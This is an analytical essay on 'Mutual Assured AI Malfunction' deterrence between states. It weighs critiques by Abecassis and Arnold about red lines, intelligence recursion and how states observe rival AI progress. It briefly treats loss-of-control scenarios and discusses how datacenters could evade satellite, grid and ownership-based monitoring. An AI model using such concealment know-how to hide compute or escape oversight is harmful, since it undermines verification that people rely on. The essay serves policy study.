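# "Refining MAIM" and Jason Ross Arnold's critique: the conditions for stable AI deterrence

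## The MAIM proposal and the conditions it has to meet

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that are developing advanced artificial intelligence. A state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and this expectation is meant to keep it from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They modeled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike because the other could still strike back.

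Two critics soon asked whether such a threat would work. David Abecassis published *Refining MAIM* on 11 April 2025 with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He is a researcher there, and MIRI's staff page gives his background as research on US-China competition and the design of strategy video games. His essay is part of a series whose authors, MIRI notes, speak only for themselves. Jason Ross Arnold published *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* in AI Frontiers on 14 August 2025. Arnold chairs the political science department at Virginia Commonwealth University, and AI Frontiers lists his books on government secrecy, leakers and Cold War intelligence.

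Abecassis concludes that MAIM, as Hendrycks and his co-authors describe it, is unlikely to be effective or stable. Arnold thinks it could work, but only after states fix the problems with observing each other's progress. Neither objects to the threat of force itself. Abecassis even opens with a 2023 op-ed in which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a moratorium on frontier AI that its signatories would enforce by bombing a rogue datacenter if necessary.

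Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to both of them and to other critics on 22 September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks is also editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, the magazine that had published Arnold's critique.

### Why a rival's superintelligence would be a threat

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their case for sabotage starts with what would happen if a rival state built such a system. The rival could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, including states that had no part in building it, or keep control and hold power that no other state could match. Another government doesn't need to know which will happen, because either outcome would threaten its survival.

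The case where the rival keeps control needs more argument, because nuclear-armed states have coexisted with stronger rivals for decades. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence would speed up all later military invention. It might give a state "subnuclear dominance", the ability to subdue opponents without disturbing nuclear deterrence. Or it might give a state a "strategic monopoly", in which the nuclear balance fails because one side can track the other's submarines and mobile launchers, or can intercept its retaliatory strike.

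Some researchers doubt the monopoly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the MAIM debate by the AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney, adds that states can cut nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal would probably leave some warheads usable, potentially dozens. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack. MAIM depends on that fear, at least at first, but a government that trusts its own nuclear deterrent has less reason to attack a nuclear power over a datacenter.

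The fear is worse because AI progress could suddenly speed up. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs build their successors through fully autonomous research and development. They ask the reader to imagine one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, and then 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, it would fit a decade of development into a year, and a small lead could become a very large one. They think a full-speed recursion with today's safeguards would probably lead to a loss of control, and they worry that officials will run the risk anyway if the alternative is to fall behind. Before the first atomic test, they note, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They suggest that governments in an AI race might accept a double-digit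 percentage.

### Maiming attacks, and how to keep them from starting a war

A "maiming attack" is any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the options on an escalation ladder, from mild and covert responses to severe and open ones. Their ladder starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and then physical strikes on datacenters or the power plants that feed them. It ends with broader hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. They expect that physical strikes will probably be unnecessary. Abecassis thinks a ladder is useful because it gives the target a chance to back down and lets an attacker who is unsure of the milder methods try them before going further.

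Delaney distinguishes two claims that Hendrycks and his co-authors make about this arrangement. The first is a prediction that rivals will threaten or carry out sabotage, so no state will reach superintelligence alone. The second is advice that people should try to bring about and stabilize a standoff under mutual threat, because it is the safest path likely to be available. The prediction could be right and the advice wrong if, for instance, sabotage led to a nuclear war. One difficulty for the prediction is that, beyond export controls, nobody yet sees states making such threats or carrying them out. Abecassis raises why this is so as a question for further study.

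Hendrycks and colleagues want the powers to make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a general war. They want states to improve their ability to carry out cyberattacks, so that they have an option less severe than missile strikes. They recommend building large datacenters far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Because threats work poorly on extremists and rogue regimes, they also want controls on smuggling to keep these groups from getting large stocks of AI chips.

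Other measures require a state to leave itself exposed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose similar formal understandings that nobody will fortify datacenters against attack. They also propose inspections, in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from a datacenter that runs consumer chatbots. They suggest, in an idea they call speculative, that AI inspectors might eventually examine code on site and report only whether the facility complies, so that no human inspector would see any secrets. They also hold that the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis regards this argument as circular.

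A government could move its datacenters to the desert without anyone's agreement, but inspections and limits on fortification need a rival's consent. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that minimal forms of MAIM require no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. The version that could be in place soonest is therefore also less stable. Even voluntary exposure creates a security problem. Delaney infers that a supporter of MAIM should want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals must be able to see in. Yet *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for strict protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained AI, against terrorists and other rogue actors. Companies would have to find a way to let Chinese intelligence see in while keeping everyone else out.

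Hendrycks and his co-authors see the standoff as a temporary way to postpone superintelligence while states work out how to verify each other's conduct.

### Retaliation and preemption

MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests. MAD depends on retaliation, so each side has to be able to absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, which is why the superpowers hid missiles in submarines. Under MAIM, a state acts preemptively, disabling a rival's project because it expects danger from it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program and describe the original paper's parallel with MAD as a teaching device.

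The historical cases in that paper support them, since they are cases of preventive attack. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union before it could grow stronger, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. Neither attack took place, so the cases are decent evidence that leaders will consider a preventive attack but rather weak evidence that they will carry one out.

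Dropping the comparison with MAD removes some objections. In an earlier critique, Delaney and Peter Wildeford argued that MAIM lacks MAD's reliable retaliation and that a state might not be able to tell who had sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither reliable retaliation nor attribution, because sabotage under MAIM is not a response to an attack, and the prospect of losing a project can deter a government even if it would never learn who was responsible.

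But preemption depends far more than retaliation on knowing what the rival is doing, and on both sides knowing what would provoke an attack. A state that retaliates is responding to an unmistakable event, a nuclear explosion on its territory, while a state that preempts has to judge what an unfinished project will become. Delaney points out that an AI project reaches no definitive moment at which it becomes dangerous enough to attack. If the state judges wrongly, it will have attacked a nuclear-armed rival needlessly.

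### Denial and punishment

To test the proposal, Abecassis first defines deterrence as imposing penalties on an action to make it less attractive. The deterrer is the party that wants to dissuade another from acting. It announces a red line, the act or threshold that will trigger a response, and commits to imposing a penalty if the other party crosses it.

His example is the United States' effort to deter China from a large-scale attack on Taiwan. The red line is the start of such an attack, but it is implicit because Washington has a policy of "strategic ambiguity" about what it would do. The threat is possible American military intervention together with severe economic damage, and it works if Beijing judges that these consequences outweigh the value of taking Taiwan.

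Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial makes an action likely to fail. The classic example is arming an ally to resist an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the action, such as economic sanctions, so that the aggressor would be worse off even if it succeeded. Most of MAIM's ladder is denial, because sabotage aims to make the project fail, but the top rung is punishment because it threatens assets outside AI.

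Abecassis takes the theory behind this from *Understanding Deterrence*, a short 2018 RAND Corporation survey of the field by the political scientist Michael Mazarr, which Osinga and Sweijs (2021) reprinted with slight revisions in *Deterrence in the 21st Century*. Abecassis draws from it the idea that denial, where it is credible, is more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. Mazarr's own term is "more reliable". He argues that troops in an invader's path are hard to misread, whereas an aggressor can persuade itself that the defender won't carry out a punishment once the risks of escalation become real. Mazarr later joined two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, in a critique of MAIM that Arnold recommends.

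I'm not sure that this advantage carries over to AI.

 

Troops who defend Taiwan stand on Taiwanese soil, while denial under MAIM means breaking something inside the rival's own country, which the rival may well see as an attack. But MAIM has an advantage over the American commitment to Taiwan because each state is protecting its own survival. Mazarr observes that aggressors often doubt a promise to defend a third party but seldom doubt that a state will fight for itself.

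### The seven conditions

From these pieces Abecassis builds a checklist. Deterrence succeeds, on his account, when all of the following hold:

1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the line.
3. The deterrer can communicate the line clearly.
4. The deterrer's capability is credible: the other side believes it has the means to carry out the threat.
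5. The deterrer's will is credible: the other side believes it would go through with the threat despite the cost to itself.
6. The threat has enough potency, meaning that the threatened cost outweighs what the deterred party expects to gain.
7. The deterred party responds to costs and benefits.

The last of these asks for less than perfect rationality. A government only has to take consequences into account when it decides.

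Deterring a Chinese invasion of Taiwan meets several of the conditions easily. The red line is the invasion itself, which is also the action the United States wants to prevent, and an invasion fleet would be hard to hide. It is less certain that the United States would fight, or that fighting would hurt China enough to deter it. The condition of clear communication is only partly met, because Washington is deliberately vague about what it would do. If deterrence works anyway, partial clarity must be enough, which is close to what Hendrycks and Khoja say in defense of MAIM. The conditions that Taiwan meets easily are hard to meet with AI, because research advances in small steps, inside ordinary-looking buildings, and much of the work that leads toward an intelligence recursion also produces better commercial software.

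Abecassis's checklist draws on Mazarr, who names three conditions for successful deterrence: how strongly the aggressor is motivated, how clear the defender is about what it forbids and what it will do, and whether the aggressor believes in the defender's capability and will. The checklist's items on communication, capability, will and potency follow these closely. It also includes monitoring and the impossibility of going around the line, which Mazarr does not list separately, presumably because his main examples are armies crossing borders, as in Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990. He does discuss "salami slicing", a series of encroachments each too small to justify a major response, and Abecassis applies that worry to AI.

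Mazarr also insists that deterrence depends on what the potential aggressor perceives, regardless of the real balance of forces. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 against the odds because its leaders believed the alternative was national ruin. A government convinced that its rival is about to reach superintelligence might reason the same way. If so, the threat of sabotage that would merely slow it down would do little to deter it.

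Mazarr recommends reassurance alongside threats for such cases. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling's point that the threatened pain has to appear contingent on the other side's behavior. If China expected the United States to sabotage its AI projects whether or not it held back, it would gain nothing by holding back. Abecassis's checklist doesn't include reassurance, and he mentions inducements and assurances about sharing the benefits of AI only at the end of his essay, as a subject for later research. An eighth condition, that a state which stays behind the line can count on being left alone, would fit naturally on his list.

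## Where to draw the red line

Abecassis thinks the main problem with MAIM is that it lacks a clear red line. His first condition is that nobody can get around the line, and his third is that the deterrer can communicate it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang never define one precisely. They want to deter "destabilizing AI projects", and their appendix lists some critical capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research and development.

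The last of these, the intelligence recursion, is the line that critics mostly argue about. Hendrycks proposed it in a post on X that Abecassis quotes. He described thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, and expected that this would take months and that rivals could notice and sabotage it. A comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* makes the same case in nearly the same words. It adds that a recursion deserves a line, unlike ordinary AI development, because it could turn a small lead into a very large one. In the September reply, written after both remarks, Hendrycks and Khoja keep recursion as a line but put more weight on the claim that deterrence doesn't need a precise one.

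### Why recursion makes a poor line

A red line at a recursion is about as late as a state can draw one. Companies already let AIs write software on their own, which Abecassis accepts as ordinary use, but the same systems might be redirected to produce a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. He calls the gap between these two uses the "breakout" distance, and argues that it is so short that the deterring state would have to detect the change and respond at a speed that seems practically unattainable.

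A country can also approach the line in small steps. The help that AI gives to AI researchers grows gradually, so no step is much worse than the last, and an attack in response to any of them would look unreasonable. Wildeford and Delaney make the same objection. Delaney later added that a country could slowly expand its computing power and its training runs without ever giving its rival an obvious occasion to intervene.

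Abecassis considers forbidding the capability that makes a recursion possible, before anyone puts it to use, but finds problems with this remedy. AI models improve broadly, so a company that trains a model to program better also makes it better at AI research, whether or not it means to. The line would therefore have to cover a great deal of commercial development that Hendrycks and his co-authors hope to allow. Developers also can't predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, so a country could cross the line without intending to. And a model keeps improving after its main training, through further rounds of training and through software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks, so it might pass every test when the main training ends and still be over the line months later.

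### How much AI research is already automated

Figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrate a gradual approach to the red line. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

Claude can also do parts of research other than writing code. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment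 themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Anthropic concluded that it had not reached recursive self-improvement, because its staff still had better judgment than Claude about which problems to pursue and which results to trust.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular public measures of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Campbell (2026) reported the first figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

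METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October examining research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the speedup. The environmental organization Globaia adds in its summary that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life".

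So Anthropic had not crossed the line of full autonomy by the autumn of 2026. It is much harder to say when it will. The figures show no clear threshold, and the last human contribution to disappear would be judgment about what to work on, which could fade while people still formally approve each project.

Even the easier line that Anthropic has set for itself is hard to place. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company's safety policy defines a threshold of dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic meets when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. In November, the company wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed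 it. METR's estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and fall to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These people disagree even though they want to cooperate and some of them have seen confidential data.

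A country might also gain a dangerous lead without ever making its research fully autonomous, and this difficulty seems to me worse for the first condition. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before full automation.

Cotra's arithmetic gives an idea of how much can happen before then. She treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the gains from better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally to progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace while computing power grew no faster than before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Improving algorithms takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In her simple model these matter equally, so output grows with the square root of labor,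 and labor has to rise by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times. She then allows for good ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at a very uncertain guess of ten times. If that is right, each researcher would already be doing ten days' work in a day by the time the pace of progress had doubled.

A government could keep a few dozen people in charge of research directions, truthfully deny that its program was fully autonomous, and still pull ahead of its rivals. Anthropic thinks AI development is probably heading toward a future of this kind, in which people set directions and judge results while a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. Rewording the red line to forbid "mostly" automated research would require someone to define how much automation counts as "mostly".

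### Moving the line back to chips and computing power

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip fabrication or at the concentration of computing power in datacenters. He acknowledges that this would forestall advanced AI altogether and that states would have to wait longer for some of its benefits. But the line would be well ahead of the danger, since a chip plant takes years to build and a software update cannot create one.

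His essay gives no numbers, but a draft treaty he wrote with three MIRI colleagues seven months later does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt AI progress before AIs can automate AI research. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It sets a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training of a model that already exists. Chip clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, widely used Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would be allowed only in monitored facilities. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed would need about four years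 to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

These limits are strict enough that the treaty would forbid companies to repeat training runs they had already completed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could still use existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and they think setting them too high would be far worse than setting them too low.

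Other proposals show how much guesswork is involved. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares several limits, from the 10²¹ FLOP that Miotti and Wasil suggest to the campaign group PauseAI's 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten thousand times as high. Any of these limits would satisfy the condition of clear communication, since a government can state it in a sentence. Whether it would satisfy the first condition depends on what a model trained just below the limit can do.

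That also changes with time, because as algorithms improve, the same amount of computing produces a more capable model. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify, and to enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The ban closes a gap, but it brings back some of the vagueness that the numbers were supposed to remove, because someone has to decide which research counts.

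Companies have already built the datacenters that the draft treaty would regulate, so a state that tried to impose its limits by threat alone would be ordering its rival to give up something it has. Schelling called this compellence and considered it generally harder than deterrence, because the target has to back down visibly. The draft treaty instead starts from consent and holds disruption of forbidden projects in reserve. The proposal acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

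In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies instead compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers this to counting computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, then called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without a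 penalty, the proposal is an agreement on pacing rather than a form of deterrence.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls perplexity an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. He argues that it leaves out much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a cap would push them toward more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and complete tasks. The last objection is Abecassis's point about growth after training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of that growth using open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If the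 leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

### Whether the line has to be precise

Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics ask for too much precision. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive, yet no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Much of the law also relies on words like "reasonable" that nobody defines in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to attack at "AGI", or human-level AI, would be too vague to shape expectations. But they think a fleet of AIs engineering its own successors is specific enough to start from.

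This is a good answer to the demand for perfect clarity. Some uncertainty about the red line also discourages a rival from advancing in small steps. A government that doesn't know which step will provoke an attack has a reason to stop early, whereas a precise line encourages it to go right up to the limit. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft in NATO airspace. Nobody has announced exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure that nothing would.

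But Russia still sends aircraft across the border, which weakens the example. Ambiguity may discourage large violations but not small ones, and in AI the small ones add up. The power grid is an even weaker comparison. A rival gives up almost nothing by leaving a grid alone, while holding back on AI means giving up commercial and military gains every month. A hacker also has a fair idea of what an attack will do, whereas an AI company may learn what its model can do only after building it, which makes it hard to stay safely short of a line whose position is also unclear.

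The state making the threat can keep its rival guessing by leaving its red line ambiguous, but its own officials still need some standard for deciding when to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing talks between governments to narrow the uncertainty. If talks fail, they say, the rival will learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it has gone too far. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution. A company whose training run fails for no apparent reason will look for a bug. For sabotage to work as a message, the target has to recognize it as sabotage and have some idea of who did it and why.

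The question remains whether a red line at recursion comes too late. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most forecasts a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence. They attribute to Abecassis the view that it could take days to weeks, but in his essay he gives no figure and says only that others find it plausible that a recursion would be too fast to answer. The 2026 evidence favors the shorter end of the months-to-years range. Cotra calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, starting from research that people still direct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates in the same way and puts full recursion less than a year away. A few months would be enough for a cyberattack that a government had already prepared, but barely enough for an escalation ladder,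 where the attacker is supposed to pause after each step to see whether the rival backs down.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, the inspections that MAIM recommends could support other red lines with wider safety margins. This concedes a good deal to Abecassis, and the remaining disagreement is partly about which red lines to set first. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with recursion and a degree of ambiguity, then add stricter lines as inspections make them enforceable. Abecassis doubts that the threat can produce those inspections, so he would start with chip plants and datacenters, which he thinks states could monitor in practice.

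## What rivals can observe

A red line can deter a rival only if the state that drew it can tell when the rival has crossed it. Monitoring is the second of Abecassis's conditions, and Arnold bases nearly all of his critique on it. Abecassis points out that if developers can't foresee what their own models will be able to do, a foreign government is even less able to, because it has to judge from a distance, partly by interpreting spies' reports of what the developers expect. Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that the United States and China are both prone to misjudge each other's progress, and that a mistake in either direction could threaten their survival.

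### False alarms and missed warnings

A false positive is a false alarm. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States activates its sabotage plans, and China may retaliate. A false negative is a failure to detect a real advance. In Arnold's example, American spies miss a powerful new model architecture (the basic design of an AI system) in a Chinese laboratory, and China reaches superintelligence while the United States does nothing.

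Hendrycks and colleagues know about the first danger, so they want states to learn to tell a destabilizing project from a datacenter that serves consumers. Arnold credits them for this but doubts that either government would tell the two apart accurately and in time.

A false alarm in the spring of 2026 lends some support to his doubt, although it had nothing to do with AI progress. During the war with Iran, the American military circulated a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command had generated the report with a language model, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. It is much harder to check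 how close a laboratory is to superintelligence than to check what a ship is carrying.

### Why progress is hard to see

Arnold thinks the MAIM proposal relies too heavily on monitoring computing power, chips and datacenters. The proposal also mentions the professional activities of a rival's scientists. But a country can improve its AI without constructing new facilities, through better algorithms, new architectures and ways of learning more from less data.

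Arnold's historical case is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025. DeepSeek built the model with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than leading American models required, and its developers credited better algorithms, among other things. Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. The publication inferred that the intelligence agencies "had not gone beyond initial research" and so had given no warning.

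The case shows that counting chips can mislead. It is weaker evidence that nobody could have known about R1 in advance, since The Cipher Brief faults the agencies for doing too little research. R1 didn't put China ahead. Wildeford and Delaney judged in 2025 that the two countries were probably only months apart, in an estimate Hendrycks and Khoja cite. With a gap that small, a half-year error in an intelligence estimate can make the trailing country look like the leader. The world learned about R1 because DeepSeek published it, which a government hiding a bid for dominance would not do.

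The first superintelligence would probably be harder to detect than the first Soviet atomic test, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the test on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe it had happened until they saw more evidence. The essay argues that a superintelligence would probably leave no equivalent trace, and that people might take some time to recognize it.

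Progress may also be too fast for anyone to detect in time. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days. Spies and inspectors could do little that quickly. An intelligence recursion lasting months would leave more time, but a government that needs three months to become confident would use up much of it.

Rivals also have many laboratories to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen developing frontier models in the United States, and several more in allied countries. He thinks China has the easier task, because security at American companies is "shockingly lax" and open societies restrict counterintelligence more. Leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, which helps American analysts, but their laboratories are harder to infiltrate. The companies have close ties to the government and must assist it at any time.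 American analysts would therefore see less and presumably make more mistakes, even if China behaved well.

A large intelligence service might be able to monitor a dozen laboratories, but a single project split among many hidden sites would be much harder to follow. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a split is unlikely for now, because frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in datacenters too large and hot to put underground easily. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests AI-assisted inspections for a far future in which development is less centralized. Arnold objects that the tools for such inspections don't exist yet and may arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds.

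Finally, spying can cause escalation. A company that finds an intruder in its network can't easily tell whether he came to monitor its progress or to steal its secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying during the Cold War, but Arnold notes that botched missions nearly caused dangerous escalations. He expects both sides to be extremely secretive, and perhaps to spread disinformation that makes their progress look slower than it is. He considers such deceit rational, since rivals have less reason to sabotage a country that seems to be behind.

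### How false alarms lead to attacks

Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is near superintelligence. Its intelligence service raises an alarm in 80% of the cases where the rival is near, and in 10% of the cases where it isn't. In 1,000 such situations, the results would be as follows.

| | Rival is near | Rival is not near | Total |
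|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are correct, or about 30%. Suppose the government loses 100 if it waits and the rival is near, nothing if it waits and the rival isn't near, and 20 if it attacks in either case. After an alarm, the expected loss from waiting is about 30, so the government attacks. It would attack whenever it put the chance that the rival is near above 20%. About 70% of its attacks hit a harmless project, even though it is acting in its own interest and its intelligence service is fairly good. It also misses 10 of the 50 real threats.

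Better intelligence would help a great deal. If the false alarm rate fell from 10% to 1%, about 80% of alarms would be correct. Worse intelligence would also prevent the mistaken attacks, because with a false alarm rate above about 17%, fewer than 20% of alarms would be correct and the government would ignore them. Between roughly 4% and 17%, the government would act on alarms that are more likely to be wrong than right.

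Arnold adds the danger of a "preemptive spiral", in which each government expects its rival to attack if the rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, and so decides it had better attack first. Waiting then carries a risk even when the rival's project is harmless. If this risk adds 5 to the harm from waiting in the illustration, the government attacks at a 15% chance instead of 20%. The rival then has more to fear, so its own threshold falls too. If the added harm reached 19, the government would attack even when its intelligence service had found nothing, because there would still be a roughly 1% chance that the service had missed something.

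But the spiral works only if attacking first protects the attacker. A nuclear first strike might do that by destroying the rival's missiles on the ground. A cyberattack on a datacenter leaves the rival's hackers and missiles intact and gives the rival a reason to use them. So striking first delays the rival's superintelligence but doesn't protect the attacker's own project from sabotage, and fear of that sabotage is what drives the spiral. Arnold's argument better explains why a government would act on thin evidence than why two governments would race to strike.

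Whether a government attacks also depends on how much it would lose by waiting. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. If he is right, a government that misses one warning can still respond later. In the illustration, the government stops attacking on an alarm once the loss from wrongly waiting falls below about 67. Mazarr acknowledges that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, so leaders who expect a sudden leap might attack anyway.

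### What an outsider can see

Arnold wants states to track algorithms, architectures and data efficiency as closely as hardware, and to track talent and energy too. He also wants clear thresholds for action but doesn't propose any. A threshold helps only if the state can measure the indicator it is based on, and outsiders can see some of these indicators much better than others.

Energy use is among the easiest signs to observe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, which could be detected by analyzing the power grid. But a state might avoid the grid by using reactors like those on some aircraft carriers, which produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. Chips are also getting about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year. At that rate, the same computing would need less than 10 megawatts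 after five and a half years.

Satellite detection begins to fail for datacenters below roughly 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A 10-megawatt datacenter holds about 10,000 H100s, and its cooling equipment looks unusually large for such a small building. The cooling for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container. In one test, a program for finding datacenters in satellite images identified every site above 10 megawatts. It missed every smaller site, but the test included only four of them.

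Small sites can still carry out large training runs. If H100s run at half their top speed, 10,000 of them could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1 in about nine days, and 1,000 could do so in about three months. R1 is far from superintelligence, and leading models take more computing power. But as algorithms improve, a dangerous project can fit into a smaller building, so the algorithmic advances Arnold worries about also weaken the best method for observing datacenters.

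Investigators can also use ownership records to look for hidden projects. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the facilities for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They think a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out a secret one. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines underwater sites as another possible hiding place.

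Even with a complete map of datacenters, a rival could mistake a cloud business for an intelligence recursion, which is Arnold's false positive. A satellite image can show that a building is full of chips, but not what they are used for. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic could determine this at declared sites. All of these methods require the host country's cooperation.

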